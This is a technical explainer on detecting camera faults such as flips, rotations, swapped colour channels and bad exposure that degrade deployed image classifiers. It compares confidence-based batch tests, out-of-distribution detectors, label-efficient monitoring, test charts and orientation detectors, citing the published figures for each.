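For ResNet50 with swapped red and blue channels, TV is 0.18, so the AUC can be at most 0.66. Sun and Lampert measured an AUC of 0.62. If a camera takes 1,000 pictures a day and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%, the system raises ten false alarms on a normal day and at most 190 alarms a day after a colour swap. A single alarm is weak evidence of a fault, but a jump in the daily count would be much stronger.

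The bounds do not apply to tests that examine the picture itself, because the pixels contain far more information than one score.

### How the scores react to each fault

The table uses Sun and Lampert's figures to give the AUC, with TV in brackets, for each fault except the horizontal flip. The fractions for dark and bright pictures are the factor $c$ from the exposure formulas, where 1/2 is mild and 1/50 is extreme.

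| Fault | MobileNet25 | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 0.68 (0.27) | 0.70 (0.30) | 0.70 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.34) | 0.62 (0.21) |
| 90° turn | 0.69 (0.29) | 0.70 (0.29) | 0.71 (0.30) | 0.74 (0.35) | 0.62 (0.20) |
| 180° turn | 0.68 (0.27) | 0.71 (0.30) | 0.70 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.34) | 0.62 (0.20) |
| 270° turn | 0.69 (0.29) | 0.70 (0.30) | 0.71 (0.30) | 0.74 (0.35) | 0.62 (0.20) |
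| Red and blue swapped | 0.58 (0.12) | 0.60 (0.14) | 0.62 (0.18) | 0.62 (0.17) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Too dark, 1/2 | 0.53 (0.04) | 0.61 (0.15) | 0.55 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.02) |
| Too dark, 1/5 | 0.65 (0.21) | 0.77 (0.39) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.72 (0.30) | 0.52 (0.04) |
| Too dark, 1/20 | 0.91 (0.66) | 0.93 (0.70) | 0.94 (0.73) | 0.97 (0.81) | 0.67 (0.25) |
| Too dark, 1/50 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.91 (0.76) | 0.99 (0.91) | 0.99 (0.94) | 0.90 (0.62) |
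| Too bright, 1/2 | 0.54 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.30) | 0.59 (0.13) | 0.65 (0.20) | 0.50 (0.02) |
| Too bright, 1/5 | 0.68 (0.28) | 0.79 (0.44) | 0.79 (0.42) | 0.84 (0.52) | 0.54 (0.05) |
| Too bright, 1/20 | 0.91 (0.66) | 0.96 (0.79) | 0.95 (0.76) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.75 (0.39) |
| Too bright, 1/50 | 1.00 (0.97) | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.98 (0.87) | 1.00 (0.96) | 0.93 (0.70) |

Horizontal flips cannot be detected from the scores of any of the five networks, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52 and a TV of at most 0.03. This does no harm where mirroring does not affect accuracy, as in Maheshwari's tests. In their 2018 preprint, Sun and Lampert add that some ready-made networks may be more sensitive to mirroring, and advise checking before assuming otherwise.

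Vertical flips and rotations all have similar effects. The AUCs for the 180° rotation and the vertical flip never differ by more than 0.01, which supports the earlier estimate that an upside-down camera reduces accuracy about as much as a vertical flip does. Swapped colours change the scores less than an upside-down picture does, and they also reduce ResNet-50's accuracy less.

Moderate exposure faults barely change NASNetAlarge's scores. At $c = 1/5$, the AUC is only 0.52 for dark pictures and 0.54 for bright ones, even though the darkening is equivalent to losing about five stops of light. The simulation leaves out noise and clipping, so real faults of the same size might change the scores more.

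Sun and Lampert found that as exposure worsens, the usual high-confidence peak in the distribution of VGG19's scores gradually shrinks and a second peak grows at low confidence. At intermediate exposures both peaks exist, so the network still labels many pictures with high confidence even though its average score has fallen.

AUC can also understate how much the scores have changed. When the factor for dark pictures goes from 1/20 to 1/50, MobileNet25's AUC falls from 0.91 to 0.89, but TV rises from 0.66 to 0.71. A threshold test detects only low scores. Nearly black pictures give the network almost the same input, so their scores may bunch together at a value that is not especially low, and only a test that compares the whole distribution can detect this.

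### Steady confidence and wrong labels

Sun and Lampert warn that steady scores are less useful for finding a fault and do not mean that the labels are still correct, so NASNetAlarge's steady scores do not show that it copes best with these faults. Their best evidence is a dead-pixel test, in which they turned randomly chosen pixels in each picture pure black or pure white. NASNetAlarge's AUC was 0.88 with 60% of the pixels dead but only 0.55 with 80% dead, so the confidence scores looked almost normal again. When every pixel was randomly black or white, the network labelled every picture "window screen", with a higher average confidence than it had for normal photographs.

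Confidence can stay exactly the same while accuracy falls to nearly zero. The nearly perfect classifier for "turn left" and "turn right" signs, trained without flips, mislabels nearly every sign when the camera image is mirrored, with its usual high confidence. If both signs are equally common and equally easy to recognise, the distribution of scores and the share of each label do not change. Unlabelled pictures of signs would then not reveal the fault, however many were collected, unless something else in the scene, such as writing, showed that the image was mirrored.

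*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of one. If nothing is known about how the new data relate to the training data, unlabelled data can show exactly which inputs occur but not how the scores relate to the true classes. The limit does not apply under some restrictions, such as when only the class proportions can change. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore relies on such an assumption, which a mirrored camera pointed at road signs can violate.

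### How KS(conf) tests a batch

KS(conf), short for "Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of confidences", uses two stages to compare the classifier's confidence scores on a batch of pictures with scores recorded under normal conditions.

The first stage, calibration, happens once. The classifier labels $n$ pictures taken under normal conditions, and the program sorts their confidence scores from lowest to highest, $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$. It then builds a function $F$ that turns any score $p$ into its rank among these, as a fraction between 0 and 1. For $p$ between $Z_k$ and $Z_{k+1}$,

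$$F(p) = \frac{k}{n+1} + \frac{p - Z_k}{(n+1)(Z_{k+1} - Z_k)}$$

with $Z_0 = 0$ and $Z_{n+1} = 1$. If the calibration scores are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98, these four values become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A new score of 0.80 lies halfway between the second and the third, so it becomes 0.5. (Four pictures keep the arithmetic short. Sun and Lampert used 50,000.)

The second stage runs regularly while the classifier is in use. The program takes the scores of $m$ new pictures, applies $F$ to each and sorts the results, $Z'_1, \dots, Z'_m$. Under normal conditions, these transformed scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the network's original scores looked like. The KS statistic measures the largest departure from an even spread:

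$$\text{KS} = \max_{k}\ \max\left( Z'_k - \frac{k-1}{m},\ \ \frac{k}{m} - Z'_k \right)$$

Suppose four new pictures have scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, which become 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 after the transformation. The largest departure from an even spread is at 0.50, because all four transformed scores are at or below that value and an even spread would put only half of them there. The KS statistic is therefore 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

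Even normal pictures never give exactly 0, because a small batch is uneven by chance. The program raises an alarm only if the statistic exceeds a threshold, which depends on the batch size and on the false positive rate $\alpha$ that the operator accepts:

$$\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{-0.5\,\ln(\alpha/2)}{m}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $m = 300$ this gives 0.094, close to the exact value of 0.0934. The approximation is less accurate for tiny batches like the one in the example. The exact threshold is 0.83 for three pictures and 0.67 for five, so a statistic of 0.50 from four pictures does not justify an alarm. The same statistic from 300 pictures would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

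The test needs only the confidence scores, so it works on a trained classifier whose internals are hidden. It adds almost no computing time, and the operator can change $\alpha$ without repeating the calibration. Consistent overconfidence in the network is not a problem, because the test depends only on how the new scores rank among the old ones.

### Why not just compare the averages?

A simpler batch test raises an alarm when the average confidence falls too low. For many changes this works about as well as KS(conf), and sometimes it needs slightly fewer pictures. But it misses changes that raise confidence. Sun and Lampert showed the five networks photographs of bobcats, which are not among ImageNet's classes, and the networks were more confident than usual. With batches of 1,000 pictures and an FPR of 1%, KS(conf) detected the bobcats every time and the test for a low average never did.

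The difference matters for a frozen camera, which sends the same picture over and over. KS(conf) can detect this fault because the scores lack variety, whereas a test on single pictures can't if the repeated picture is an ordinary one. If all the transformed scores equal some value $z$, the KS(conf) statistic is the larger of $z$ and $1 - z$, so it is always at least 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.29 for 30 pictures at $\alpha = 0.01$. In batches of 1,000 copies of an ordinary ImageNet picture, the test for a low average detected the fault in only 40% of cases.

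Another idea is to watch which labels the classifier returns, since swapped colours might produce a run of unusual ones. Sun and Lampert tried a standard chi-squared test of the label frequencies, but it raised far too many false alarms. As a rule of thumb, that test needs at least five expected pictures per class, or 5,000 pictures for 1,000 equally common classes. For 20 equally common products it would need only 100, so the idea may be worth trying again with small label lists. However, such a test would also react to changes in what customers buy.

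### How many pictures the test needs

The next table gives the smallest batch in which KS(conf) detected each fault at $\alpha = 0.01$. A dash means even 10,000 pictures were not enough.

| Fault | MobileNet25 | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | – | – | – | – | – |
| Vertical flip | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 90° turn | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
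| 180° turn | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 270° turn | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Red and blue swapped | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Too dark, 1/2 | 10,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Too dark, 1/5 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Too dark, 1/20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Too dark, 1/50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Too bright, 1/2 | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 | – |
| Too bright, 1/5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 3,000 |
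| Too bright, 1/20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Too bright, 1/50 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

A turned camera takes 100 to 300 pictures to detect, and a colour swap takes 300 to 3,000. Sun and Lampert tried only certain batch sizes, and 100 and 300 were consecutive, so the difference between them means little. They counted a fault as detected only if the test raised the alarm in all of 10,000 random batches, so smaller batches would often reveal the same fault. The test also has many chances to detect a fault that lasts for days.

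The thresholds explain most of these numbers. Apart from random variation, the KS statistic can't be larger than TV, so a batch has to be big enough to bring the threshold well below TV. With swapped colours, ResNet50 has a TV of 0.18. The threshold is 0.161 for 100 pictures, which leaves almost no margin, but only 0.093 for 300. NASNetAlarge has a TV of 0.07, and the threshold is clearly below that only with 1,000 (0.051) or 3,000 (0.030) pictures. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many pictures.

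How long this takes depends on how often the camera takes pictures. One that photographs 20 products an hour around the clock collects 300 pictures in 15 hours and 3,000 in just over six days. A camera on a busy sorting machine might do it in minutes.

### How many false alarms to expect

With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, a system that tests once an hour raises about seven false alarms in a 30-day month (1% of 720 tests), even when nothing is wrong with the camera. Sun and Lampert cite research showing that too many false alarms lead operators to ignore alarms or switch them off.

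Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0001 cuts this to about one false alarm in 14 months. The threshold for 300 pictures then rises from 0.093 to 0.128, which is still low enough to detect an upside-down camera in most of the networks. Keeping the threshold at 0.093 would take a little under twice as many pictures per batch. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms by a similar amount if the batches are independent, and delays the discovery of a lasting fault by only an hour.

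When the alarm goes off, the operator learns that the scores have changed but not why. The 2018 version of the method therefore shows a few suspicious pictures with the warning. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and selects pictures from the interval that contains the most transformed scores. This was designed for cases where only some pictures are unusual, such as a new product among familiar ones. If the camera is upside down, every picture shows the problem, so the program could select any of them.

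### When the reference or the batch is wrong

KS(conf) detects changes from the reference, so it can't find a fault that was already present when the reference was recorded. Sun and Lampert recommend recording it when the system is installed, while an expert is still there to check that conditions are normal. But that is also when a camera is most likely to be mounted wrongly or connected to code with the wrong channel order. If the expert misses an upside-down camera, the test treats the scores from its pictures as normal and may raise the alarm when somebody turns the camera the right way up. An upside-down picture is easy to spot on a screen, but swapped colours may look normal there.

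Calibrating with the developers' own validation pictures avoids this problem, because they predate the camera's installation. But a shop's pictures differ from the developers' in many other ways, such as background, lighting and product mix, so the test might raise the alarm on the first day and never stop. Pictures from a similar site, taken with a camera of the same type that is known to work, might be a better reference, though no study seems to have tried this.

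The threshold formula also assumes that the pictures in a batch are independent, which successive video frames are not. If a batch of 300 frames shows ten scenes, each in 30 almost identical frames, the KS statistic is about the same as for ten independent pictures. According to the tables of Sun and Lampert, the statistic for ten independent pictures taken under normal conditions exceeds 0.247 half of the time by chance. The program compares it with the threshold for 300 pictures, which is 0.093, so well over half of the tests on such batches give a false alarm even when the camera is healthy. KS(conf) is sensitive to repeated frames, which lets it detect a frozen camera but also makes it react to an empty counter at night.

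Taking one frame per customer or per product reduces the problem, but a full batch then takes longer to collect. Sun and Lampert left a video version to future work and expected it to need more elaborate calibration.

Alarms caused by harmless changes are harder to avoid. Given enough pictures, the test detects any difference in the scores, however small. With a batch of 10,000, the threshold is only 0.016, so the test may raise an alarm just because people buy different things in the evening than in the morning. Sun and Lampert count this as a shortcoming and suggest moderate batch sizes. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that other methods that compare distributions without labels have the same problem. Calibrating over whole days and weeks would include the usual variation, but it would also widen the normal range and make the test less sensitive to a fault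 that appears only at certain hours.

### Out-of-distribution detectors on ImageNet-ES

Researchers have developed many other scores for out-of-distribution detection, which means judging whether a picture is unlike the training data. Most were designed to recognise objects of unknown classes, such as a bobcat shown to a classifier that has no label for it. Baek and colleagues tested five of these scores with the network EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet-ES, their collection of photographs of a screen taken with many camera settings.

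The oldest of the five methods, MSP (maximum softmax probability), is the confidence score. ODIN also uses the softmax output, but first softens the scores and changes the picture slightly to raise the confidence. The three newer methods use the network's internal values. ReAct caps unusually large values, ASH removes most of the values and simplifies the rest, and ViM measures how far a picture's internal description lies from the patterns typical of the training data.

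Baek and colleagues first asked whether the detectors treat badly exposed photographs as normal or as foreign. The detectors did neither consistently, because their scores were spread over the whole range between ordinary pictures and pictures of unknown things. The researchers therefore adopted a definition that suits camera faults better, in which a detector should accept a photograph if the network labels it correctly and reject it otherwise.

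The older methods did better by this standard. For each of 54 combinations of lighting and manual camera settings, Baek and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over 1,000 photographs and compared the result with the network's accuracy. MSP and ODIN scores tracked accuracy fairly well, but ReAct, ASH and ViM scores tracked it less closely. As accuracy approached zero, ViM's scores rose steeply, so it accepted many photographs that the network had labelled wrongly. When the scores were used to accept or reject individual photographs, MSP, ODIN and ReAct all beat ViM and ASH.

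The ranking changed on five collections of pictures of unknown classes, where ViM did best. Baek and colleagues suspect that recent progress in detecting unknown classes has come at the expense of detecting changes in how a picture was taken. A developer who picks the detector with the best published scores could therefore get one that is worse at detecting camera faults.

Some benchmarks now reward this behaviour by design. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on a "full-spectrum" benchmark, which counts pictures with altered appearance as normal as long as they show a known class. This suits a detector meant to spot unknown objects in any weather, but it means that flagging a distorted picture of a known object counts as an error, even if the classifier mislabels the picture.

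The good result for MSP is consistent with the poor results for single pictures in the first table, because the correlation is between averages over 1,000 photographs, with exposures that range from almost black to almost white. ODIN also did well on ImageNet-ES, but it added little when Sun and Lampert tried it on single pictures of unknown animals and on video frames. It raised the AUC by at most 0.07, even though they chose its settings to get the best possible result.

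Several detectors may be less likely to all miss the same fault. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) describes how to merge two or more detection scores and apply the result to single images or batches, for ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

### Newer ways to monitor without labels

D3M, a recent method from *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), is designed to raise the alarm only when a change lowers accuracy. It measures disagreement between similar classifiers. To do this, it replaces the network's last layer with one that returns a range of plausible class scores instead of a single set. For each batch, it draws many alternative sets of labels from this range and counts how often each set disagrees with the classifier's usual labels. It raises the alarm if the highest disagreement rate is unusually high compared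 with batches from normal operation.

The reasoning is that classifiers which fit the training data equally well tend to agree on familiar pictures and disagree on pictures they get wrong. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each of four methods detected a harmful change from 10, 20 or 50 pictures. The tissue slides come from different hospitals, which stain and photograph them differently, so this test is closer to a camera fault than the CIFAR-10.1 test is. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer version of a popular collection of small pictures, which researchers put together in a subtly different way.

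| Method | Slides, 10 | Slides, 20 | Slides, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 20 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 16 | 38 | 87 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Deep ensemble | 14 | 26 | 82 | 33 | 52 | 68 |
| Detectron | 97 | 100 | 96 | 37 | 54 | 83 |
| D3M | 89 | 93 | 99 | 40 | 45 | 74 |

BBSD tests for changes in the distribution of the classifier's outputs, much as KS(conf) does. With ten slides, it detected the change in 16% of trials, while D3M detected it in 89% and Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, in 97%. Disagreement methods can therefore detect some changes with far fewer pictures than methods that use confidence alone.

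These detection rates come with a false positive rate of up to 10%. At one test an hour, that would mean up to 72 false alarms a month. Detectron also needs the original training data and has to adjust networks while the system is in use. D3M avoids both but requires training a special last layer, so it does not suit a classifier that the operator can't change. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's results vary a lot between runs when batches are small.

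In a test with hospital records, D3M raised few alarms over a harmless change. The model, trained on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, lost little or no accuracy in later years. Nguyen and colleagues did not test flips, colour swaps or wrong exposure. Classifiers trained on the same unmirrored road signs would probably agree on the wrong answer for the mirrored ones.

Another approach estimates the accuracy itself. If confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 would be correct, and the average score of a batch would equal its accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust the scores separately for each class and combine several adjusted scores. They report more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave on natural and medical pictures, including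 some with changes in how the pictures were taken.

Calibration tends to fail when conditions change. Earlier studies summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that it gets worse on shifted data, even where some of the accuracy survives, and that accuracy estimates based on confidence get worse too. In the extreme case of NASNetAlarge's confident "window screen" labels, an estimate based on the model's raw scores would have put accuracy above normal when every label was wrong.

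No study seems to have repeated Sun and Lampert's measurements on the transformers and multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether these models react to an upside-down camera more like VGG19, whose scores change clearly, or more like NASNetAlarge.

### What a few true labels add

Some of the latest methods need some true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses them for a small sample and uses predictions as stand-in labels for the rest of the data. Suppose the error rate estimated from the stand-in labels is 20% over all pictures and 19% on the sample, but the sample's error rate based on true labels is 42%. The stand-in estimate for the sample is 23 points too low, so 23 points are added to the overall estimate, giving 43%.

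*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) describes a way to choose which pictures people should label. The method divides the pictures into groups, samples more heavily where errors seem likely, and corrects for this in the final estimate. For the same number of labels, the estimate is more precise than with grouping or uneven sampling alone. A poor guess about where the errors are reduces the gain in precision but does not bias the estimate.

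For these faults, even a plain random sample of labelled pictures would often be enough. In Maheshwari's tests, a vertical flip lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 52%. An accuracy estimate from 100 labelled pictures has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 24-point drop would stand out. The 14-point drop that the same type of network showed with swapped colours would usually be visible too. One person can label 100 pictures in perhaps an hour, and the check needs no reference from a working camera other than the accuracy the developers promised. It would also expose the mirrored road signs.

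## Which checks on the images themselves catch which faults?

Different faults need different checks because each changes different properties of an image. Flips and rotations leave every brightness and colour statistic unchanged, so only a check that uses position can detect them. A channel swap exchanges the red and blue averages. Incorrect exposure shifts all three colour averages and may clip some values.

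Suppose a picture has four pixels, two of a wooden shelf at (180, 140, 100), one of a wall at (120, 100, 80) and one of a red cup at (200, 60, 40). The table shows what each fault does to the picture's averages and its 12 stored values.

| Fault | Average red | Average green | Average blue | Values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 110 | 80 | 0 of 12 |
| Any flip or turn | 170 | 110 | 80 | 0 of 12 |
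| Red and blue swapped | 80 | 110 | 170 | 0 of 12 |
| 2.2 stops too dark | 85 | 55 | 40 | 0 of 12 |
| 2.2 stops too bright | 251 | 208 | 160 | 5 of 12 |

A histogram counts how many pixels have each value, regardless of their position, so no monitor based on histograms can detect that an image has been flipped or rotated.

A monitor that converts images to greyscale first will also tend to miss a colour swap. The usual formula for brightness is $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, so swapping red and blue changes brightness by $0.185(B - R)$. In the example, average brightness falls from 125 to 108, about the same drop as dimming the light by half a stop.

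### Comparing two programs on the same picture

The most direct check for a software fault is to run one stored picture through the app and through a program that prepares it correctly, then compare the results. ML-EXray, a debugging tool by Qiu and colleagues, automates this. The developer adds a few lines of code so that the app logs the array it passes to the network. ML-EXray then runs the same pictures through a reference pipeline, which prepares them as in training, and compares the two logs.

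To find the cause of a difference, it uses assertions, which are short tests that raise an error under a stated condition. The one for channel order works in three steps:

1. Compare the app's array with the reference array, allowing for tiny rounding differences. If they match, stop.
2. If they differ, exchange red and blue in the app's array.
3. Compare again. If the arrays now match, report a channel swap.

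For a network that expects values from −1 to 1, the red cup's pixel should be (0.57, −0.53, −0.69). If the app produces (−0.69, −0.53, 0.57), the first comparison fails and the second, with red and blue swapped, succeeds. ML-EXray also has built-in assertions for orientation, resizing and value range. A developer could write an orientation test the same way, by trying the seven other combinations of 90-degree rotation and mirroring.

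The channel assertion can miss a swap that occurs with another fault. If the app also resizes pictures differently, the arrays still don't match after the exchange, and the assertion raises no error. Even a harmless difference could have this effect. Dakkak and colleagues found that two common image libraries, PIL and OpenCV, decode the same JPEG file slightly differently along edges. Measuring the difference for every candidate and reporting the smallest would be safer. The test picture also has to be colourful and asymmetric, because a grey one matches in either channel order.

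The checks need little time, memory or code. In tests on two phones, logging added at most 3 milliseconds per frame, which was 2.3% of the running time on the main processor and 15% on the faster graphics chip. It used up to 4 MB of memory. The assertions run offline. Qiu and colleagues counted four lines of code for a check on image preparation with the tool, and 25 without it. Logging every layer, which is for finding faults inside the network, takes much longer, from 14 seconds to over 100.

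Both programs receive the same picture, so this comparison can't reveal an upside-down camera or a bad exposure. It also depends on the reference being right. A developer who wrongly believes a network needs BGR and writes both programs that way will get a perfect match. ML-EXray therefore includes ready-made reference pipelines for widely used networks.

### A test chart in front of the camera

A printed chart tests the whole path from the lens to the network. The installer holds it in front of the camera, takes one picture and inspects the array that the network receives. A viewing program may show a correct picture even when that array is faulty, because browsers can apply the orientation tag and OpenCV's display function expects BGR.

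An upward arrow alone is a poor test mark because it looks the same when mirrored left to right. A capital F looks different in all eight orientations, and so does a square with four different corners. If the corners are red, green, white and black, a program can identify the fault from their positions.

| Fault | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | red | green | white | black |
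| Mirrored | green | red | black | white |
| Vertical flip | white | black | red | green |
| Upside down | black | white | green | red |
| 90° clockwise | white | red | black | green |
| Red and blue swapped | blue | green | white | black |

The green, white and black corners keep their colours when the red and blue channels are swapped, so they always show the orientation, and the red corner shows the channel order. Exact pixel values can separate similar faults: if the red corner normally reads (200, 60, 40) in RGB, swapping red and blue leaves the green value at 60, while swapping U and V in a YUV image raises it to about 99.

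The white and black corners of the chart help check exposure. If the white corner has a pixel value of 255, some detail in pale objects is probably lost, and if it has a value of 60, the picture is far too dark. A chart photographed at noon doesn't show whether the exposure will be right at dusk.

The installer of a camera that looks straight down at a conveyor belt also needs to know which side of the belt was at the top in the training pictures. Nothing in the scene shows this, so the developers have to write it down.

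### Matching a fixed camera to a stored view

A fixed camera should keep recording the same background. Once the operator has used the chart to confirm that the setup is correct, they can store a reference frame and compare later pictures with it.

In the simplest version, a program puts the new picture into each of the eight orientations and measures the average difference from the reference. Suppose the reference has the rows (200, 180) and (60, 40), and the new picture has the rows (42, 61) and (178, 203). They differ by an average of 140 levels per pixel as stored. Rotating the new picture by 180° gives (203, 178) and (61, 42), which reduces the average difference to 2. To cover colour swaps, the program can also try each orientation with red and blue exchanged, for a total of 16 candidates.

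This comparison fails if the camera has shifted slightly, because the pixels no longer line up. Methods that match keypoints, which are distinctive spots such as corners, are less affected. *Camera Tampering Detection for Outdoor IoT Systems* (Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster, 2026) describes such a method for a wildlife camera. The program counts the keypoints that a new picture shares with eight stored greyscale pictures, taken at different times of day and in different weather. If there are too few matches, it reports an abnormal picture and checks for blur or a blocked lens. Otherwise it calculates the rotation from the matching points and reports a turned camera if the angle exceeds 50°.

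On 1,200 pictures, half of them abnormal, the keypoint method was right 90.5% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 58 of the 600 normal pictures, nearly one in ten. A small convolutional network reached 99.75%, but it needed 2,400 training pictures from the same installation, half of them showing faults. Attarha and colleagues note that moving the camera would require a new set. The keypoint method needs no faulty examples and takes up under 9 KB. Its 50° limit allows it to detect a quarter turn or an upside-down camera, but not a bracket that has slipped by 10°. It also can't detect a colour swap, because it works on greyscale images.

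Security researchers usually divide camera tampering into covered, defocused and moved cameras, and they include accidental causes such as strong wind, according to *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (2023). In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) compared several lightweight monitors on short video clips. They made five versions of each of 80 clips, which were one unchanged, one with a sudden change in lighting, one with a shifted or rotated view, one with a covered lens and one with a replaced scene. The table gives the percentage of clips in the first three versions that set off each monitor.

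| Monitor | Unchanged | Lighting step | View shifted or rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in average brightness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss of edges | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Change in histogram | 15 | 100 | 21 |
| Difference from a clean frame | 31 | 100 | 96 |

The brightness monitor flagged moved views no more often than unchanged ones. The histogram monitor did slightly better, probably because a moved view brings new things into the frame. Comparing each frame with a clean one detected nearly every move but also flagged almost a third of the unchanged clips. A separate keypoint test detected all the moved views but falsely flagged half of the normal clips.

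Ma and colleagues count an alarm triggered by a lighting step as a mistake because they want to detect tampering, but the same alarm would be useful for a classifier that fails in the dark. Their brightness monitor ignored the steps because it raises an alarm only when brightness changes by more than 80 levels between two frames. It would miss a fall from 120 to 40, a loss of 3.5 stops, which is outside the two-stop range in which the classifiers tested by Kotseruba and Tsotsos worked best. It would also miss nightfall, however dark the picture became, because each frame is nearly as bright as the one before.

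Thresholds and trained monitors often don't transfer between cameras, so each camera needs its own reference and limits. Ma and colleagues adapted a ResNet18 to recognise tampering on one camera, where it detected 89% of tampered frames with a false positive rate of 5%. On a second camera, no threshold detected any tampering at that false positive rate.

Some views can't be used as a reference. An empty conveyor belt looks almost the same upside down, a dark yard has few keypoints, and a hand-held or vehicle-mounted camera has no fixed background.

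### Colour averages

In the four-pixel example, average red is 2.1 times average blue, and after a channel swap it is 0.47 times average blue. A convenient measure is the logarithm of this ratio,

$$d = \ln\frac{\text{average red}}{\text{average blue}}$$

which is 0.75 before the swap and −0.75 after it. The swap always reverses the sign. Under-exposure multiplies both averages by the same factor, so it leaves $d$ alone, and over-exposure does too until values start to clip. The check therefore separates a colour fault from an exposure fault.

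How many pictures it takes depends on how colourful the scene is and how much $d$ varies from picture to picture. If $d$ has an average of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $n$ unrelated pictures has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. Asking for the average to lie at least three standard errors from zero gives

$$n \ge \left(\frac{3s}{\bar d}\right)^2$$

With $\bar d = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$, the check needs 81 pictures. In a nearly grey scene, with $\bar d = 0.02$ and the same $s$, it needs 2,025. It never works in a truly grey scene. Automatic white balance makes this worse because some cameras adjust the colours until the average is close to grey. For such a camera, it helps to measure one object of known colour, such as a painted door, instead of the whole frame.

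Many security cameras switch to black and white at night. Red and blue are then equal and $d$ is zero, so the program should skip those hours. Coloured lighting can also shift $d$, but a change of lamp seldom reverses it exactly.

### Brightness and clipped pixels

Average brightness gives a rough estimate of an exposure error. If a camera's average stored value halves while the scene stays the same, the picture has lost about 2.2 stops of light. An alarm set at that level would go off at about the point where the classifiers in the SNAP tests began to get worse. The same conversion underestimates over-exposure, because clipped values can't rise. In the four-pixel example, doubling the stored values raises average red from 170 to 251, instead of the 340 it would reach without clipping.

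The share of clipped values works better for images that are too bright. A program counts the values at or near 0 and 255 and compares their share with the camera's normal one, because a lamp in view is always white and a yard at night is mostly black. A low share does not prove that the exposure is right. The phone photographs that Martin and colleagues took 2.6 stops too bright contained no saturated pixels, and in the example, the picture that is 2.2 stops too dark has no clipped values.

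Both measures depend on what is in front of the camera. A black van that stops in view lowers the average brightness just as a failing lamp does. Comparing the fixed background with the reference from the same time of day helps tell the two apart, and so do the camera's logged settings. If the shutter time is at its longest and the gain at its highest, automatic exposure has reached its limit, and the picture will darken if the light falls further.

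### Orientation detectors

When there is no fixed background, a program can judge from a picture's content which way is up. In *Why my photos look sideways or upside down?*, Swami, Deshpande and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet to identify which of four quarter turns a picture had been given, using 45,000 photographs in all four orientations. The network was right for 95% of pictures in two collections of scenes and for 91% in two others, which contained more animals, bicycles and other objects that were rare in training. They cite an accuracy of 98% for people.

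They also showed that an unbalanced test can overstate a detector's accuracy. An earlier method had reached 92% accuracy on a collection in which 72% of the pictures were upright and none were upside down. When the three orientations present were equally represented, its accuracy fell to 65%.

Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, tested three newer detectors on photographs of objects, rooms and buildings. Two of them, check_orientation and deep-image-orientation-detection, are convolutional networks that choose between the quarter turns. The third, part of a model called G3T, estimates the direction of gravity. The table gives the percentage of photographs that were upright after each detector corrected them.

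| Detector | Already upright | Turned by 90° | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| check_orientation | 97 | 98 | 96 |
| deep-image-orientation-detection | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| G3T gravity estimator | 100 | 97 | 15 |

The gravity estimator never rotated an upright photograph, but it missed most upside-down ones, so it is a poor choice for checking ceiling cameras. The other two methods wrongly rotated 3% to 5% of upright photographs, and whether that matters depends on how the pictures arrive. Suppose users upload 10,000 phone photographs and 1% are sideways. A detector with the first row's figures would flag 98 of the 100 sideways photographs and 297 upright ones, so about three quarters of the photographs it flags would be upright.

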